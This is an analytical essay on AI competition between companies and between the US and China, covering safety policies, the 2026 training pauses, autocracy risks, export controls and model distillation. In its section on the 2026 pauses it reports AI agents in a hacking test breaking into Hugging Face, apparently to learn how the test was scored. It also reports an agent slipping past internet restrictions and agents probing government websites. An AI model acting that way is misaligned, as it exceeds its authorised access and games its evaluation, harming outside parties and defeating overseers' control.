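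Anthropic has kept its current safeguards despite competition. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to maintaining protections at least as strong, whatever its competitors do. It described the cost of these safeguards as reasonable and says that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers. In 2026 it gave up a promise about future safeguards that might have cost far more, or that no company could have built alone. This suggests that competition puts expensive precautions at risk well before cheap ones.

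### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped.

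On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and many research jobs would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing those runs need, a heavy burden for a company that competes on how quickly it can train models.

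OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar failures, and it found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training of its top models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the decision to an agent that got past internet restrictions during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Within days, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled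 the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions count against the idea that companies in a race will never stop. Giving up a planned release is an especially large sacrifice, because rivals can win the customers who would have used it. But the August pause was short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model that had prompted much of the concern, on 3 September.

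The pauses also came after something had gone wrong. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so even a purely selfish company would have good reasons to stop. The race models are mainly about harm to everyone else and precautions that a company has to take before it has seen any harm. OpenAI has a poor record on such precautions. In 2025 it said it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level, but when it announced a rewrite in August 2026, it had already concluded that Astra might have reached that level.

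Anthropic's training delay in November is better evidence of care, since its main reasons were about safety. The delay came nine months after the company dropped its promise to pause. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic had made clear that it remained free to pause even when its rules did not require it, and the July version still listed an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A reader of the policy would have expected the company to become less willing to stop, but it stopped work at least twice in 2026.

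Competition may still affect how long a company is willing to wait. At a briefing on OpenAI's new safety controls, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, described an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development outside the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can make companies more careful as well as less careful. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and others copy it because they want the same employees, customers and good press. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the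 practice.

Safety policies have spread in roughly this way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have them. It is hard to tell how much competition for staff and customers contributed, because AI companies also made voluntary safety commitments to governments in 2023 and 2024, which would have encouraged them to write such policies anyway.

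Imitation can also spread weaker safety policies. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will treat version 3.0 as permission to weaken their own, without adopting the risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced with it.

Amodei argues that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can race to the top, and that this encourages its rivals to do both. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He also cites Amodei's admission that the race to the top works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could set an example from second place and put less pressure on everyone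 else to hurry.

That last point is strong, but how much it matters depends on how fast the others would go if Anthropic fell back, and nobody has measured this. If they would continue at nearly the same speed, Anthropic would lose influence by falling back and gain little safety. If they are mostly reacting to Anthropic, its lead is part of the problem it wants to solve. Amodei says his company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it does not.

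Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more sceptical. He believes Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is genuinely concerned about AI, but notes that the company was winning the commercial race and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. He also thinks Amodei favours rules that would give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors. A company can profit from beliefs it sincerely holds, so these interests are a reason to check Anthropic's claims rather than dismiss them.

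### How the China argument reached Washington

Competition between companies does not explain why governments have done so little to restrain them. Opponents of AI regulation have often argued that it would let China take the lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

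In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, cited the rivalry with China. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The state's governor vetoed the bill. The following year, the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. In its submission to the Trump administration on AI policy, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data.

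Officials have made the same case. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". The administration opened its 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, by describing the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

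Such statements may also make AI development in China less careful. When the plan was released, one Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

Transformer's account has its own slant. The publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving, pays for work on AI risk and has close links with Anthropic, and the article draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with colleagues who believe the race is overstated. The article is good evidence that companies used the argument widely, but it can't show how many bills the argument defeated, because a legislator who votes against regulation and mentions China may simply dislike regulation.

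The argument can also support more regulation. The Biden administration used it to justify export controls that are among the heaviest restrictions any government has placed on the AI industry. As Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Some governments have passed AI laws despite the competition. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act require frontier developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI has published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. These rules require less of companies than compulsory testing would. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game, and he notes that Anthropic wrote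 one framework for California's law and kept its own policy alongside it.

### Which rivalry explains which lapse

Competition between companies is enough to explain Anthropic's retreat from its pledge. The company's argument is about other developers in general, and would apply equally if they were all American. Rivalry between states contributed indirectly. Anthropic had hoped that governments would require every developer to adopt the more burdensome safeguards, but it says that safety made little progress in Washington because policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Since no common rule was in prospect, keeping the pledge would have meant adopting those safeguards alone.

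OpenAI's exception covers any frontier developer, so either an American or a Chinese rival could trigger it. Congress could prevent American rivals from triggering it by requiring every American developer to maintain strong safeguards. But it could not impose that requirement on a Chinese company that released a dangerous model without safeguards.

The Hugging Face break-in is harder to attribute. Monitoring takes computing power that a company could otherwise use for training, so commercial pressure might explain why OpenAI had not been watching the model, but the lapse could also have been an ordinary oversight. Fear of China is an even weaker explanation, because monitoring that one model would probably have made little difference to a lead over China.

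Companies cited rivalry between states to argue against regulation, but they often had commercial reasons for doing so. Meta funded advertisements warning that China might overtake the United States. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Meta, resisted tighter export controls, which are meant to prevent that. A member need not agree with everything its trade group does, and some opponents of export controls sincerely believe that selling American technology abroad is the better way to win. Still, a company that cared mainly about staying ahead of China would have to weigh rules that slow China as seriously as rules that slow its own work.

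China may not be running the race these companies describe. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. However, several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and Beijing could change its priorities. Whether or not Beijing is racing, American politicians can vote down a safety law because they fear losing.

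## How dangerous would an autocratic lead in AI be?

A politician who votes against an AI safety law for fear of falling behind China assumes that falling behind would be very bad. Amodei and his company especially fear that a leading autocracy could overpower other countries and that its own people could never remove it from power. There is some evidence for the second fear and much less for the first.

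### How a lead could grow

One reason for alarm is that AI can help build better AI. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and so find more ways to get a better model out of the same chips. As models take over more of that research, the best model speeds up work on its successor. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) uses this reasoning to argue that an advantage in compute becomes a durable lead in AI, and says the democracies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

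A lead of the same length can become more dangerous if AI speeds up research. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart, and research runs twice as fast once a country's AI reaches a certain level. The leader makes a year's worth of ordinary progress in the six months before the follower reaches that level. The follower then speeds up too, so the lead stays at six months, but the gap in capability has doubled. If AI sped up research twentyfold, a six-month lead would equal ten years of progress at the old rate. The lead would lengthen only if the leader also had more compute or slowed its rival, and it would shrink if the follower stole or distilled the leader's models.

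The leader could then use its AI to overpower others. In June 2026, Amodei imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses that assigns 10 million each to military strategy and several other tasks, including drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He wrote that a nation three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. About five centuries separate those two armies, so he is assuming, without offering a calculation, that AI could produce centuries of military progress in three years.

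Hacking is a less speculative example. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which selected partners received in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

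### Ruling with fewer people

Amodei describes four tools that could strengthen an autocracy:

- **Autonomous weapons.** A swarm of millions of armed drones could defeat a foreign army, or follow every citizen at home.
- **Surveillance.** AI that could break into almost any computer could read a whole country's messages and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so.
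- **Propaganda.** An AI assistant that had known someone for years could gradually change what they believe.
- **Strategic planning.** AI could advise a ruler on diplomacy and war, and on how best to use the other three tools.

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. An order to fire on a crowd passes through officers and soldiers, some of whom may refuse, warn the protesters or change sides. A secret police force needs informers and clerks, any of whom may leak. Amodei argues that this restricts how repressive an autocracy can be, because there is often a limit to how inhumane people are willing to be. Drones and surveillance software would have no such limit unless somebody built one in. A ruler who controlled these systems could lose the support of most soldiers and officials and still stay in power.

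This could make repression last even if no country pulled ahead. Suppose China and the United States had equally capable AI. Each could fend off the other's drones and hackers, so neither could conquer the other. But ordinary Chinese citizens would have no powerful AI of their own, and American AI would not protect them from their government. Amodei compares this to the rival blocs in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Repressive governments would also be less likely to be defeated in war, which is how Nazi rule in Germany ended.

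The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that a ruler who needs fewer people would need almost none. Somebody would still have to run the data centres, repair the drones and decide whose commands the software obeys. Those people would have more power over the ruler than any ordinary soldier has today, and he might reasonably fear them. He would also have to trust the AI, which his engineers might not have aligned any better than American companies have aligned theirs.

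### What facial recognition did in China

Evidence that AI already helps an autocracy comes from facial recognition, a much simpler technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how local police in China bought and used it in the 2010s. They had records of 9,267 instances of unrest and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

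They first tested whether unrest led the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38, when they used only the variation in unrest predicted by the weather and unrest elsewhere. This makes it less likely that something else, such as a local economic boom, caused both the unrest and the purchases.

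The police bought more AI in places where they had seen unrest, which made it harder to tell whether the technology worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when the weather made protest more likely. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half, while cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by other parts of local government had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run or more modern local governments. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the simplest analysis it just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, though it passes once the analysis accounts for differences in population.

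The study also gives some support to the idea that rulers will need fewer people. A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. But the departments still needed people to interpret what the software found.

Repression also helped the industry. Within two years of winning a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, companies were producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. An autocracy's demand for control can therefore fund innovation, which is evidence against the idea that repression will hold China's AI companies back.

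Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability has rested mainly on AI, at least so far. They found that facial recognition made some protests less likely, which is far from making a population unable to rebel. Their finding does not show how much more protest a far stronger system would prevent.

More recently, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) studied how such systems come to serve repression. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six of them, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Russia's Sfera and American licence-plate readers. The researchers expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same ones in both, such as police use of data that the state had collected for other purposes, and staff who ignored the rules on human oversight. The study compared how the systems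 were designed and run, not how much harm they did, so it does not show that all six are equally dangerous. It does suggest that courts and laws matter as well as technology, and that a democracy's lead in AI would not by itself prevent abuse.

Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that human officers could not have managed alone. They did this without leading the world in AI. An autocracy can repress its own citizens without the best technology because they have little to fight back with, but to conquer other states it needs better technology than theirs. Keeping China behind in AI would therefore do more to prevent conquest than to prevent repression.

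### Would nuclear weapons still deter an attack?

A nuclear-armed country can threaten to retaliate against an invader, however good the invader's drones are. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect missile launches. He admits that all of this may be impossible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

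In his reply, he underestimates how certain an attacker would have to be. A single surviving submarine could destroy many cities, and no government could rehearse an attack on all of another country's nuclear forces at once. Leaders whose own capital city was at risk might not be willing to attack just because an AI system assured them the plan would work.

Amodei has a better argument, which holds even if nuclear weapons still work. An attacker might bet that no president would start a nuclear war over a swarm of drones. Or it might gain control through surveillance and propaganda, so gradually that there is never an obvious moment to retaliate. Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons, would be at much greater risk than the United States.

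If deterrence holds, it also protects China. A coalition of democracies with the best AI could not force a nuclear-armed government to stop spying on its citizens, though Amodei hopes such a coalition could contain autocracies and limit how they use AI against their own people. The coalition could refuse to sell chips to that government, which might limit the most advanced surveillance but would not remove its existing systems.

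### From a better model to a stronger army

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a lead in AI models would quickly change the balance of military power. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he disputes Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy a new model's military capabilities within weeks. He studied more than ten technologies with many uses and found that they all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and it mattered most in communications, transport and logistics rather than in spectacular new weapons.

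American experience supports him. Halem (2025) argues that the United States is losing its ability to deter China because its defence industry cannot produce and maintain enough advanced weapons, not because it has failed to innovate. Halem wants more missiles, drones and submarines. A better AI model might help design them, but the United States would still have to build the factories to make them.

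A close race could still be dangerous for the United States. Amodei argued in 2025 that if China had equally good AI, its capacity for mass production could give it the stronger military. Ding thinks this overrates how well China puts new technology to use. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China is well behind in sharing technology and facilities between its military and civilian industries.

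Aaron Estes, a former American intelligence official, argues in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to whichever side deploys them fastest, has better data from operations and connects them to its command systems. If so, a country could have the best model and still lose because its armed forces were slow to use it.

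History may be a poor guide if AI can do much of the work needed to adopt it. People had to redesign factories and retrain armies to use electricity, but a system that outperformed human experts might do much of the redesign itself. ChinAI acknowledges that AI which improves itself could spread faster. Ding's counterexample is an OpenAI project in which three engineers produced software without writing any code by hand, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. The project shows how awkward adoption can be today, but it is weak evidence about a much more capable system. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, said in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that it is very uncertain how frontier AI will affect national power in war.

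Slow adoption is least reassuring when it comes to hacking, because a cyberattack doesn't require a new factory. China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might require its AI companies to tell the government about any they find, though Ding notes that it is unclear whom the rules cover. He also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

### A lead in what?

Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely explain what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots and uses AI in more factories. He would rather ask about specific abilities. The ability to disable American weapons by hacking would give China a serious advantage if the United States could not stop the attack or recover from it. A benchmark lead might mean very little, and might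 disappear when the next American model came out.

Anthropic partly answers him by dividing the competition into four areas: the capability of models, their use at home, their sale abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It considers the first the most important. But it does not say what a country could do to its rival with a 12-month lead that it could not do with a three-month lead. A government would need to know that to decide how much risk to accept for an extra month's lead.

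Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but assuming it will obey the Chinese government when he writes about China. This objection is less convincing, because Amodei addresses both cases in the passage Bauschard quotes. He writes that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent, and that they could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoided those risks.

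Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are about misuse, so they do not show that Chinese models are more likely to escape control. They still give people who worry mainly about safety a reason to care who leads, although American companies could lose their safety advantage by rushing to stay ahead.

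### How seeking dominance could provoke China

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state responds in kind, and both end up in more danger even if neither wanted a fight. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. Beijing might see an American lead as a sign that it was running out of time to act.

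Some Americans openly want the AI dominance that China would fear. Waller, in *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate*, writes that the United States must always dominate in AI and cannot allow an equal. Amodei's aims are more defensive, but parts of his plan would still alarm Beijing. He wants democracies to deny China chips and to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises the possibility that autocracy will be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. Chinese leaders could understand all of this correctly and still see it as a threat to their rule.

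Anthropic replies that a close race would be more dangerous, because companies and governments on both sides would be afraid to slow down for safety. It also thinks China would be more willing to discuss safety if the United States had a large lead. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support, since a leader with a larger lead can be more careful. But in that model the follower can respond only by taking more risks with its own AI, while a real government could also blockade an island or bomb a data centre.

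American restraint would not end the rivalry. Anthropic points out that China launched its main programmes to build up its chip industry years before the United States restricted exports. That leaves the United States to decide how far ahead to try to get. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States should out-compete China commercially and militarily, but that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". He would be open to a narrow deal with China on superintelligence if each side could verify the other's actions.

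### What China's government is trying to do

Chinese policy documents show that the country wants to lead in AI, but not clearly that it is racing to build powerful AI. In 2017, China's State Council set a goal for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, traces this drive to May of that year, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program defeated the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. The plan predates modern chatbots, so we cannot infer from it what Beijing thinks of them.

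China's AI+ Initiative of 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy, with targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Anthropic reads it as a plan to integrate near-frontier AI into the economy and the state, which could give China an advantage even if its models are somewhat weaker.

Anthropic also says that the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that Chinese military strategists hope AI will help them overtake the American armed forces. The Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. This evidence shows that China wants AI for military power, but not that its government expects AI to improve itself rapidly or is trying to be the first to build AI that does.

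If Beijing believed that powerful AI would settle the contest between the two countries, it might concentrate its scarce chips and money in one national project. Anthropic instead describes several laboratories that lack both. This is only weak evidence, because Beijing could keep such a project secret. On balance, the public record suggests that Beijing wants to use AI everywhere and avoid falling too far behind, rather than that it is in an all-out race.

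American progress could change that. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. If officials in Beijing also conclude that China is that far behind, they may start the race that Americans believe is already under way.

### How much risk is worth taking

Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would probably end in a permanent worldwide dictatorship should accept a lot of extra risk to prevent it, though the break-even calculation limits how much, even for them.

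People who expect a Chinese lead to bring a large but temporary military advantage have less reason to hurry. The United States could spend more on the defences that such a lead would threaten, such as secure software, anti-drone weapons and protection for nuclear forces. These would take time and money, but most do not require the United States to release its next model sooner.

People who worry mainly about a security dilemma favor a lead over China that is large enough to deter an attack but not so large that China might attack to prevent it. Nobody has worked out how many months that lead would be.

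If repression inside China is the main concern, racing is a poor remedy. Chinese police were already suppressing protests with the facial recognition of the 2010s, and an American lead would not take that technology away from them. Refusing to sell China chips and surveillance equipment might help, and the United States could do that and still take longer to test its own models.

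## How large is the lead, and how much caution could it pay for?

Amodei's plan is to deny China chips and use part of the resulting lead for safety. His example assumed a two-year lead, but most estimates put China's best models only four to ten months behind.

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic imagines two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules. In the other, the gaps stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China quickly adopts them in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap AI to much of the world.

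The paper recommends tighter controls, action against copying and more exports of American AI, but it doesn't recommend that American companies slow down. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the paper came out while Congress was debating export controls, which may explain the omission. Jeffrey Ding argues in ChinAI that several other futures are more likely than the two the paper describes. In one future that Anthropic leaves out, the United States gets its long lead and keeps racing anyway.

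### What export controls cover

An export control requires a seller to get a licence from the government, which can refuse it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has gradually tightened its rules on AI chips since October 2022 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The controls also cover what China needs to make its own chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chip-making machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024, US rules have also banned sales of the very fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research on AI risk, Huawei could put Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei would produce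 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

American policy on finished chips has been less consistent. In December 2025, President Trump cleared Nvidia's H200, one of its top chips, for sale to China. By the end of May, the Commerce Department had approved shipments of 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Few seem to have arrived. A Commerce official said in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Beijing had told its companies to hold off, to protect its own chip industry, and for much of 2026 it did more than Washington to keep the H200 out of China. In November, about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping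 Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

### Smuggling, renting and the November rule

Even so, 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some of these chips legally. In 2026, they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards of a kind normally used for gaming and design, which fall just under the legal limits. Other chips are smuggled. One network replaced the Nvidia labels on its chips with those of an invented brand. Enforcement can help. When the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

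Renting is the main way Chinese companies get access to restricted chips. Until November 2026, American law restricted selling chips to Chinese companies but let them use the same chips in data centres abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with a trained model.

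A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already abroad, if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers, and that it adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data centres already serving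 Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

The rule has weaknesses. The limit applies to one data centre or a linked group, so a Chinese company might rent 700 chips at each of several separate sites. Splitting the chips up would be awkward for training a large model, which needs closely connected chips, but good enough for answering users' questions. BIS will also judge applications case by case, and the administration that approved 879,000 chips could approve many of them. Congress has not yet passed the Chip Security Act, which is aimed at legally exported chips that end up in China. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties were pressing for the act in late November.

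The rule may still greatly affect companies that rent most of their chips abroad. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

### How Chinese companies follow American ones

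Chinese companies also save computing power through distillation, which means sending a stronger American model millions of questions and training on its answers and any visible reasoning. As CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains, this lets a company skip much of the expensive reinforcement learning behind American models.

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs can work well on a small scale. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Matching a frontier model takes far more data. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

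An analysis in ChinaTalk uses the term "drafting" instead, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. An AI developer can draft by distilling the leader's models, buying training data for much less a few months after the leader did, copying methods the leader has already shown to work, or stealing secrets.

The analysis relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculates that this should put the American companies about 13 months ahead, and that the Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation. The remaining gap of about 6.5 months is close to the one researchers observe.

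Chinese skill could account for some of those months, which makes the match less impressive than it looks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that distillation does not fully explain China's progress, and that its companies have made genuine innovations. Anson Ho replies, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, that companies with little computing power are unlikely to find new methods faster than companies with a lot. That is probably right in general, but we can't use it to divide the 6.5 months between copying and talent. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that training on model-written text is a common way to improve models, which makes the effect of copying hard to isolate.

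Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect copying, which will give a better test of how much copying has helped Chinese developers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that copiers are getting 90–99% less data, though it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Hiding the reasoning also does less to protect coding skills, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes. One of The Business Times' sources says the safeguards have helped to delay Zhipu's next flagship model. If Chinese models fall much further behind in 2027, copying was probably important, although the effect of the safeguards will be hard to separate from that of the new chip rule.

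### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they measure different things. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that published test questions make Chinese models look stronger than they are, in an analysis covered by Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at open-weight models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has published both a long-run average and a comparison of two recent models, which Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes.

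| Estimate | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's average, in ChinaTalk | About 7 months | Chinese and American models, by public release date |
| Epoch AI's recent comparison, in Tom's Hardware | 6–7 months | GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 | Leading Chinese open-weight models and the best closed models |
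| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones | Chinese and American models before June 2026 |
| ChinaTalk | 13–14 months | A hypothetical China that cannot follow American companies |

The private tests are probably the better guide, since nobody can train a model on questions they have not seen. An American government study in May found a similar gap. Release dates may also make the lead look too short, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them. ChinaTalk's writer personally estimates that this adds about two months. A lead of eight or nine months is therefore plausible, though the lead is shorter in coding, where China seems to have copied most.

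All but the last of these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time China will need to reach today's American level. If China loses its rented chips, it could need a year to make the progress that American companies made in seven months. A government that wants to use its lead to develop AI more carefully needs the second figure, which is a forecast.

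### If American companies release models later

ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies kept building at full speed but tested each model for longer before releasing it. Chinese companies would then have to wait longer for new models to copy.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January. China can match it seven months after its release by following closely, or about 13.5 months after January on its own. If the company releases the model at once, China catches up in August. If it waits until July, China catches up the following February. The lead at release is seven months in both cases, so six months of testing doesn't shorten it. But if the company waits a full year, China still matches the model on its own in February, only about six weeks after the release.

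This example assumes that China learns only from released models, but it can also learn from spies and loose talk before a release. The example also assumes that copying still works. If the new safeguards have already stopped it, delaying a release no longer slows Chinese companies, and each month of delay shortens the American lead in public models by a month. Americans can use the six months they gain from the end of copying to lengthen their lead or to release models more slowly, but they cannot use the same months for both.

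Delaying releases would also not prevent accidents inside a company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which could have happened whether or not customers had the model. ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing, because capabilities would keep growing just as fast.

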